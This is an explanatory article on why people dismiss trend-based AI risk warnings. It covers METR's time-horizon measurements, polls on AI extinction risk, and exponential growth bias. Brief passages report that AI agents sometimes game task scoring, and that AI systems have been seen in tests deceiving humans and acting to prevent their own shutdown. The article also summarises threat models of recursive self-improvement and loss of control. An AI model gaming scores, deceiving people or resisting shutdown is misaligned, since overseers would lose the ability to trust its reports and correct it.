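# Why people reject AI risk claims that rest on trends they cannot see

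## AI risk claims that personal experience cannot check

Many warnings about AI rest on evidence that people don't encounter in ordinary life. Researchers fit growth curves to years of test results, or describe what they saw inside AI companies that few outsiders can enter. Proposed explanations for why some people reject these warnings include a poor feel for fast growth, a habit of judging AI by a chatbot's visible mistakes, difficulty picturing hidden processes, and reluctance to accept bad news. Some of the doubt is also well founded, and experts share it.

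Suppose someone tells a friend that the length of task an AI system can complete has been doubling every few months, and that if this continues, such systems will soon be too capable for anyone to control. The friend answers that her chatbot cannot even put the trains in a holiday plan in the right order. The doubling and the chatbot's mistake can both be true. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In the same post, it wrote that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance.

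### Trends, hidden processes and local counterexamples

The remark about doubling is a trend-based claim, which means its evidence is a pattern across many measurements over time that no single observation can show. The remark about the trains is a local counterexample, an observation from a person's own experience offered to refute a general claim. One observation refutes a universal statement, such as "chatbots never make mistakes with timetables", but a trend-based claim describes many cases taken together and usually allows for many failures.

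A hidden-process claim is about something the public cannot observe, such as training or internal testing. METR made one in November 2026 about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI to do research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, and METR conceded that readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

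A claim can rest on both a trend and models the public has not used. The Anthropic speed-up is a change of slope in a series of test scores, and the series includes three internal models that outperform anything the public has used.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. METR notes that AI agents (models that act through software tools) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

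METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, describes how METR times tasks and tests AI agents on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates. METR then gives the AI agent six tries at every task, and reviewers check the results for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.

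Next comes the curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which $p(t) = 0.8$, which is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 1, that would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

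The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon it estimates at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the horizon of successive models has a doubling time of $d$ months, then after $m$ months it is $2^{m/d}$ times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the source of the curve, put $d$ at about seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. At the seven-month rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. More recent readings suggest a doubling time of four months, which would mean eightfold growth a year.

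Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. (His GPT-5 figure differs from the one above. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January, and the results shifted somewhat.) From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had the longest horizon on the chart at about 16 hours, and warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

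METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, mainly where a computer can check the answer, but work that needs judgement lags. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models are still improving at this work, and METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models of a year ago.

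### From measurement to warning

None of these numbers is a warning yet. To get from a time horizon to a danger, a speaker has to assert four things:

1. Present level: AI systems can now do tasks of a certain length or difficulty.
2. Rate of growth: that level has been rising by a roughly constant percentage.
3. Continuation: the growth will go on long enough to reach some far higher level.
4. Dangerous consequence: systems at that level would do grave harm, up to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

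Writers often cover all four in a few lines. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi starts from METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away, and that if it comes that fast it would be "likely to cause everyone to die". He adds that this might not happen, because the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, or people could stop the companies.

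Each step in such a claim can be wrong even if the others are right. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus disputes the present level of AI ability. He grants that Mythos is very good at coding but objects that success half the time is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes both the level and the rate of progress. He compares estimates built on METR's series with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's work, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too high at 80% success. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

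He needs that second argument because an error in the level of the horizons has little effect on a claim based on their trend. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the doubling time is unchanged and only the dates move. With a doubling time of four months, correcting a 33-fold overestimate makes each milestone about 20 months later. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Successive doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

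Someone may accept the level and the rate and still expect growth to stop. Measurements up to today cannot rule this out. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowing, but it also points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so that small differences in the data give wildly different ceilings. Continuation is therefore always partly a forecast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how one is made. In January 2026 she took the best measured horizon, about five hours, applied the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, got somewhat less than 20 hours for December, and raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. (Within weeks a new model stood at about 12.)

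The METR graph does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that people who share the graph may be thinking of mass replacement of office workers and existential risk, or of a world of material abundance. He thinks it provides almost no information about any of these.

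Belief in each link also comes in degrees. A person who gives each of the four links a 70% chance, assuming the links before it hold, gives the whole chain a 24% chance. She can fairly say that she does not believe the warning, even though most people would consider a 24% chance of catastrophe alarming in other settings.

### What one failed answer can show

An AI model's mistakes about trains in a trip plan are most relevant to what AI can do now, and even on that question they are limited evidence. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which looks beyond software, covers work as different as self-driving and operating a computer. Capability is uneven, so an AI system can do some hard tasks well and fail at some that people find easy. A failure at trip planning is therefore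 good evidence about how well that model plans trips with those tools, but weak evidence about programming and weaker still about models that a company has not released.

A single failure cannot show how fast AI is improving, because that takes results from at least two points in time. Even two results can mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If an employee had tried one such task in each of those months, and the results were independent, the most likely outcome would have been two failures, at about 42%. The chance of a failure followed by a success would have been only 35%. The most common experience would therefore have suggested no change, even though the success rate had doubled. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) also observe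 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people soon treat startling abilities as unremarkable, which makes growth hard to judge.

A failure would count against the claim that the trend in AI capabilities will continue if it persisted through successive generations of models while other abilities improved, because that would point to a real barrier. One evening with a chatbot cannot show whether a failure has persisted in this way. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that such barriers have become hard to find, since many prominent claims about what AI cannot do have quickly proved false.

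Whether an AI's failure is evidence against a dangerous consequence depends on which skill failed. Recursive self-improvement requires good judgement about research, so the useless test designs that METR collected weigh against that scenario in a way that mistakes in ordering trains do not.

### Four responses that look alike

A warning may have no visible effect on someone for at least four reasons. One is that she may never have heard the claim. In polls from late 2026, most Americans said they see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, but a person can have that general worry without having heard of time horizons or any other measured trend.

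When someone has heard the claim but doesn't believe it, it is useful to ask which step of the argument they reject. Two experiments by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner suggest that it can be a late step. As the University of Kansas reports in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, participants tended to reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

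A person may believe the claim, but it may have low salience for her, meaning that it ranks low among the problems she thinks about. Rent or a sick parent can easily rank higher. Or she may rank it high and still do nothing, perhaps because she sees nothing useful that one person could do. More evidence about doubling times might persuade someone who doubts the rate, but it would do little for someone who already accepts the whole argument and doesn't know how to act on it.

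The friend with the holiday plan has heard the claim, and her reply sounds like she doubts what AI can do now. She could also be predicting that chatbots will stay this bad, or just changing the subject. Asking her what she expects the chatbot to do with the same trains in two years would help show which she meant.

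## How many people reject these claims

In American polls from September 2026, about a quarter of adults saw little or no danger to humanity from AI. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims based on trends, such as the doubling of time horizons, because pollsters rarely ask about them.

### Polls on the threat to humanity

Politico's poll asked about the risk most directly. The London firm Public First ran it online with 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total is 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% were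 probably mostly unsure.

Not all of the 22% reject the claim outright. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could fairly call it very small and still want governments to do something about it.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found a similar share of doubters. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of adults said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, infers that the 73% who expressed concern believe the risk exists. That seems right, but the other 25% are harder to interpret. Some may think the danger is real but far off, or may have decided not to worry about things they can't change.

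CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That claim is easier to accept than one about human extinction, since a model could harm people without threatening the species.

Doubt was somewhat more common in a Russian poll. The research company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI's development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 24% called them rather exaggerated and 7% definitely exaggerated. Another 10% couldn't say. (The newspaper puts the first two groups at more than 60%, but they add up to 59%.) The 31% who called the fears exaggerated is surprising,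 because one would expect fewer people to dismiss a loss of control than to dismiss extinction. Russians may be less worried. The question may also have made doubt easier to express, because it offered exaggeration as one of two views.

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still don't rank it among their top issues. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted by the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. "Don't care" is a harsh description of these people, since AI could have been third on many of their lists.

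### How wording moves the results

The share of people who accept the danger is 73% in Quinnipiac's poll, 63% in Politico's and 27% in The Argument's. Differences in the questions probably explain much of that range. Even a very small chance of harm fits the words "could potentially threaten". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can honestly be somewhat concerned about it, but she would have to put it at perhaps one in two to call it likely. Timing matters as well, because The Argument's poll came before the summer's AI hacking incidents and the industry's warnings in September.

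Small changes in wording don't always matter. In 2023 YouGov worried that one of its questions had led respondents to assume that AI could end humanity, and that an earlier question about a pause in AI development had put them in a negative mood. It rewrote the survey and ran it again. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Only 10% called that outcome impossible.

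The answers a survey offers can have a larger effect. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that asked for a general view of AI, and he points out that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 37% did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, offered only "more harm than good" or "more good than harm". Roser's set also includes the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July survey of 1,320 adults that offered equal amounts of good and bad as an answer. The table adds a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

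| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Effect on day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Effect on society | 39% | None reported | 11% | 50% |

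Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Pew's, but its negative share is only three points higher. The middle answer can't explain the whole gap, because the questions differ in other ways too. Still, people who are mildly favourable to AI seem to choose the middle answer more than people who dislike it. In every survey the negative answers outnumber the positive ones, which is Roser's main point.

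Respondents may also treat Politico's "moderate risk" as a middle answer. It sits between two stronger answers and two weaker ones, and someone without a firm view could pick it to be safe. If those responses are not counted, the share who see a serious threat falls from 63% to 37%.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, can give badly biased results. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Such errors matter most for extreme answers that few people sincerely give. Public First ran Politico's poll online, and if the respondents had signed themselves up, the 17% figure for "almost certain" deserves more caution than Quinnipiac's figures, which come from calls to random phone numbers.

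### Good experiences and worse expectations

People rate what AI has done so far more highly than what they expect from it. In an October 2026 poll by Just Capital and Harris, the net rating (positive answers minus negative ones) was +42 for AI's effect so far and +14 for its effect over the next few years. The 28-point drop is more informative than either rating, because ratings depend so much on the question. Annenberg's respondents, for example, gave a net rating of −21 when asked about the country as a whole over ten years.

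Respondents in the Just Capital poll rated AI's future lower than their own experience with it. Many evidently expect the future to differ from what they have seen, so a good experience with AI doesn't by itself stop someone from worrying about its future. They need not have learned this from a growth curve, since news about layoffs or a general distrust of large companies could produce the same drop.

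People also tend to be more pessimistic about others' prospects than their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, more than 70% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. The two answers could both be right, since most workers would keep their jobs if AI eliminated one in ten. The same reasoning doesn't apply to human extinction, which would kill everyone.

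### Age, use and knowledge

In Russia, doubt is most common among the young. In a Russian Field survey, 41% of respondents aged 18 to 29 said fears of losing control were exaggerated, compared with 24% of those over 60. The share who called the fears justified rose with each age group, from 49% in the youngest to 55%, 62% and then 68% in the oldest.

Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older Americans. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and 11% expected a positive one. Among people 65 and over, 30% expected a negative effect and 21% a positive one. (Annenberg had only 213 respondents under 30, so their figures could be off by about 9 points.) Gallup, which surveys Americans with Bentley University, also found that attitudes toward AI had cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Gallup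 describes them as more skeptical, but people who are skeptical of AI because they think it does harm may be very ready to believe that it is dangerous.

The two countries may differ less than these numbers suggest, because the questions were about different things. An American student can expect AI to ruin her career and still find the idea of losing control of it far-fetched. Quinnipiac's March poll fits this reading, since Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs, with 81% expecting fewer of them, but its general concern about AI was close to that of other generations. In Gen Z, 21% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, compared with 16% of baby boomers and 23% of the oldest generation.

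Heavy users of AI have a much better opinion of it than people who never use it. Annenberg counted people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

| AI use in the past month | Positive effect on the US | Equal | Negative effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 22% | 54% | 15% |
| Light | 14% | 39% | 40% | 7% |
| Heavy | 29% | 37% | 29% | 5% |

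Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more, and a survey of this kind can't separate the two. Use doesn't explain the difference between age groups. Among Americans under 30, 37% were heavy users, compared with 21% of those 65 and over, so if only use mattered, the young would be more optimistic.

Heavy users were about as worried as non-users about privacy and jobs. On personal privacy, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect, and on jobs the shares were 57% and 58%. Heavy users were far more positive about education, where 44% expected AI to help, compared with 14% of non-users. Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, so its survey shows which people are optimistic about AI but not which of them would dismiss an existential risk.

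Concern about AI also varies with how much people think they know about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the share who were very concerned rose from 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI to 50% of those who said they knew a great deal. But people without much concern were also more common in these two groups, at 26% and 21%, than among the people in between, at 15%. Some of the least worried Americans have probably not heard much about AI, while others feel they know it well enough to discount the warnings, so the same message is unlikely to suit both.

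### Fear without a trend

Many of the people who fear for humanity's survival may be thinking of human misuse rather than any trend. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to make a weapon may think today's models are dangerous enough, so she needs no opinion about how fast AI is improving. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, which respondents could believe whether they thought progress was fast or slow.

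A few poll questions mention speed, but they don't measure how fast people believe AI is improving. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast". That is a judgement about what the pace ought to be. Someone who thought AI was improving slowly could still answer "too fast" if she thought schools and courts were adapting even more slowly.

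In March, Quinnipiac asked people how the pace of AI development compared with their expectations, and 51% said it was faster, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Quinnipiac didn't ask what they had expected, so someone who had predicted a revolution and someone who had predicted minor improvements could both say "about as fast" while disagreeing about how much AI has changed. The 8% therefore can't be counted as rejecting the measured rate of growth, or the 51% as accepting it.

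Most Americans have heard the warning in some form. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, though the poll doesn't show how many had seen any measurements.

There is slightly more evidence on hidden-process claims. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested what Americans knew about AI's abilities. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly assessed its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown. Researchers have seen both behaviors mostly in tests, and ordinary users would rarely notice them. Yet half the public thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The wrong answers don't show how many people had heard about the test results and rejected them,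 because someone who had never heard of them could give the same answer.

To count the people who reject a trend-based claim, pollsters would have to ask about each step of it separately. They could ask how long a task AI could complete two years ago and how long a task it can complete today, then whether people expect the growth to continue, and then whether they think the result would be dangerous. They would also need to show a random half of the sample the measured task lengths before asking. If that half gave much higher estimates of AI's progress, many of the others had probably not heard the evidence. If both halves gave the same low estimates, the cause would more likely be disbelief.

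## Underestimating exponential growth

Someone can accept the measured task lengths and the doubling time and still expect far too little AI progress over the next few years. Most people underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. Researchers call this exponential growth bias and have found it with pollution, savings and epidemics. Its effect on what people think about AI is less certain, because few studies have tested it.

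### The first experiments

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people figures for a pollution index that stood at about 3 in 1970 and grew roughly 2.7-fold a year, and asked them to predict its value for 1979. The correct answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

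The participants did expect growth to compound, but according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, which restates the 1975 result, their answers fitted a constant growth factor that was much too low. More data points didn't help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people grossly underestimated growth whether they saw numbers or graphs, although about a quarter of those who worked from numbers answered correctly.

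The bias is also linked to poor decisions. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people thought coronavirus cases grew linearly, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for distancing.

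### A worked case

Stango and Zinman's model describes the bias with a single number, $\theta$. If something grows at rate $i$ per period, then after $t$ periods it is $(1+i)^t$ times as large. A biased person perceives the growth as

$$(1+i)^{(1-\theta)t}$$

When $\theta = 0$, she judges growth correctly, and when $\theta = 1$, she sees no growth at all. For values in between, she judges growth as if less time had passed. At $\theta = 0.5$, for example, she expects six years of growth to produce what three years actually would.

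Suppose an AI system can do one-hour tasks, and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. After three years, or nine doublings, it can do tasks of $2^9 = 512$ hours. Someone who assumes linear growth sees an increase of one hour in the first four months and expects the same increase every four months, which gives 10 hours. Someone with $\theta = 0.5$ expects $2^{4.5}$, or about 23 hours.

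| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Adding an hour every four months | Perceived at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 10 hours | 23 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 512 hours is about three months of work, and 10 hours is one long day. Two people could therefore agree on what AI can do now and on the doubling time, yet one would expect AI to take on a three-month project and the other a day's work. A warning about powerful AI within three years would sound absurd to the second person.

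She would get little early warning of her mistake. Her straight-line forecast is exactly right after four months and half the true value after a year. A gap that size would fit within the uncertainty of a single METR estimate, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set Stango and Zinman's formula beside two others. Wagenaar and Sagaria's is nearly the same but has an extra multiplier. The other comes from Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, and mixes true growth with a straight line:

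$$\alpha(1+i)^t + (1-\alpha)(1+it)$$

Here $\alpha = 1$ means no bias and $\alpha = 0$ means fully linear thinking. Levy and Tasoff estimated that about a third of a representative American sample was fully biased. For everyone in between, the predicted answer depends a good deal on the formula. In the worked case, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 261 hours, while $\theta = 0.5$ gives 23. Schonger and Sele call all of these "as-if" models, meaning that they are meant to predict people's answers, not to describe how people think.

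No single value of $\theta$ fits all the evidence either. The 1975 results imply values typically above 0.8, which would reduce the 512 hours to less than 3.5. Schonger and Sele's own experiment points to smaller errors. In March 2020 they told students at Swiss universities that a country had 974 infections and asked how many it would have in 30 days. At growth of 26% a day, the correct answer was about a million and the median answer was 15,000, a $\theta$ of about 0.6. At 9% a day, the correct answer was about 13,000 and the median was 5,000, a $\theta$ of about 0.4.

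Other students in the experiment, who saw the same growth described as a doubling time, made much more accurate estimates. People usually hear METR's trend described as a doubling time, so the bias may be weaker for AI than the older experiments suggest.

Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 985,000, but most students guessed far too low. People who make this mistake about AI would see little point in slowing it down. In the worked case, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would cut the task length after three years from 512 hours to 23.

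### Faster growth and longer spans

*Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's 2018 dissertation at the University of Utah, tested how the error changes with the growth rate and the time span. In the third of six studies, he recruited 455 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They imagined putting $1 in a bank that paid one of six annual rates of return, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without a calculator or scratch paper.

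| Annual return | Correct balance, year 20 | Guessed too low | Correct balance, year 40 | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8 sextillion | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 99% | $13 nonillion | 95% |

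Meikle concluded that people guess less accurately when growth is faster and the period is longer. But he measured accuracy by how many dollars each guess was off, which makes that result almost inevitable. Someone who always guessed half the correct balance would be off by the same proportion every time, but her error in dollars would be about $3 in the top left of the table and more than $500 billion at 100% growth over 40 years.

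The conclusion still holds, at least for longer spans. All 82 people in the 50% group guessed too low for year 40. Their median guess, calculated from Meikle's figures, was about $135, which was about 80,000 times too low. For year 20, the median guess was about $40, or about 80 times too low. In Stango and Zinman's terms, $\theta$ rose from about 0.54 for year 20 to about 0.70 for year 40, so their formula would understate the error over long spans if it used a $\theta$ estimated from short ones.

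Nine doublings multiply a quantity by 512. That is between the growth of a balance over 20 years at 25% interest and at 50%, which 79% and 98% of people respectively guessed too low. Most people would probably underestimate nine doublings too if they had to guess, but Meikle himself points out that anyone thinking about technology can run the calculation.

### What people thought of AI in 2017

Meikle's first study was directly about AI. On 19 September 2017, 213 Americans on Mechanical Turk gave the year when they thought computers or robots would become, or had already become, able to do each of 12 tasks. ChatGPT was released five years later. AI systems had already beaten champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. Earlier in 2017, the program Libratus had beaten four professional poker players over 20 days.

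Meikle counted four of the tasks as clearly done.

| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Most participants expected future computers to reach milestones that Meikle says computers had already passed. For another four tasks, such as translating as well as a person or writing music that 100 random people couldn't tell from a human's, it was debatable whether computers had already succeeded. The median answers for those four ranged from 2025 to 2030, and between 15% and 30% of participants said never.

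This is good evidence that people were behind on AI news, but it hardly tests exponential growth bias. Nobody could have worked out from a growth curve that a program had won a poker tournament that year, and a mathematician who didn't follow AI could easily have missed the news. The cancer row is also doubtful, because Meikle's main example is IBM's Watson, which picked the same treatments as doctors for 99% of 1,000 patients. Choosing a treatment is a different task from identifying a type of cancer.

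The results of his second study, which had 388 participants, went against his prediction. He asked each participant one of two questions that other researchers had already asked AI experts: when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, or when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and can't tell whether a person is answering.

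| Milestone | Public, 50% chance | Experts, 50% chance | Public, 90% chance | Experts, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most human professions | 2040 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |

Meikle had expected the public to give later dates than the experts, but it gave earlier ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013, before much of the progress that people could have heard about by 2017. Meikle also had no access to the experts' individual answers, so he couldn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. He notes that the experts might have been the less accurate group. Still, this is the only one of the three studies that compared forecasts of AI's future, and it found no sign that the public expected unusually slow progress.

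Slow forecasts can also prove more accurate than fast ones. In a small pilot study, Meikle asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told him it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle took the gap as a sign that the public would be surprised by how soon it happened. As of late 2026, self-driving cars drive far less than 90% of American miles, so the experts who expected it before 2025 were wrong, and 2055 may yet prove the better guess.

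Meikle and Bonner returned to the subject in 2024 with *Unaware and Unaccepting*. By then, millions of people had used ChatGPT, and GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, was a year old. Meikle recruited several hundred Americans for the paper's two experiments. According to the University of Kansas, the paper concludes that exponential growth bias makes people prone to underestimate AI. The only question in the university's account asks people to imagine that AIs equal humans in intelligence 20 years from now and to say how positive they feel about it. This question measures how people feel about such a future, so it is more relevant to the study's other subject, the rejection of unwelcome conclusions.

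The same account accidentally demonstrates the bias. Meikle asks whether you would rather have a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and says the penny would grow to more than $184 billion. It would actually grow to about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Forecasts from 2026

The best recent comparison of the public with experts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

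| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the other two forecasts.

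The groups gave similar forecasts for 2026 but differed widely on when the horizon would reach eight hours. This would make sense if the public had more trouble with compounding, because the error grows with time. But that bias can't explain a date as late as 2037. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours at the end of December means gaining 1.5 hours in about eight months. Even if the horizon kept growing at that constant rate, without compounding, it would reach 8 hours in the spring of 2029.

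So the median member of the public gave a date eight years later than a straight-line projection. The medians for the two questions needn't come from the same people, and a cautious forecaster will allow for wars, regulation and technical barriers. But many participants must have expected progress to slow sharply, or had so little idea that they picked a distant year. A straight line through the experts' forecast for 2026 reaches 8 hours in late summer 2028, but they also gave a later date, 2030. The superforecasters' date is close to the experts'.

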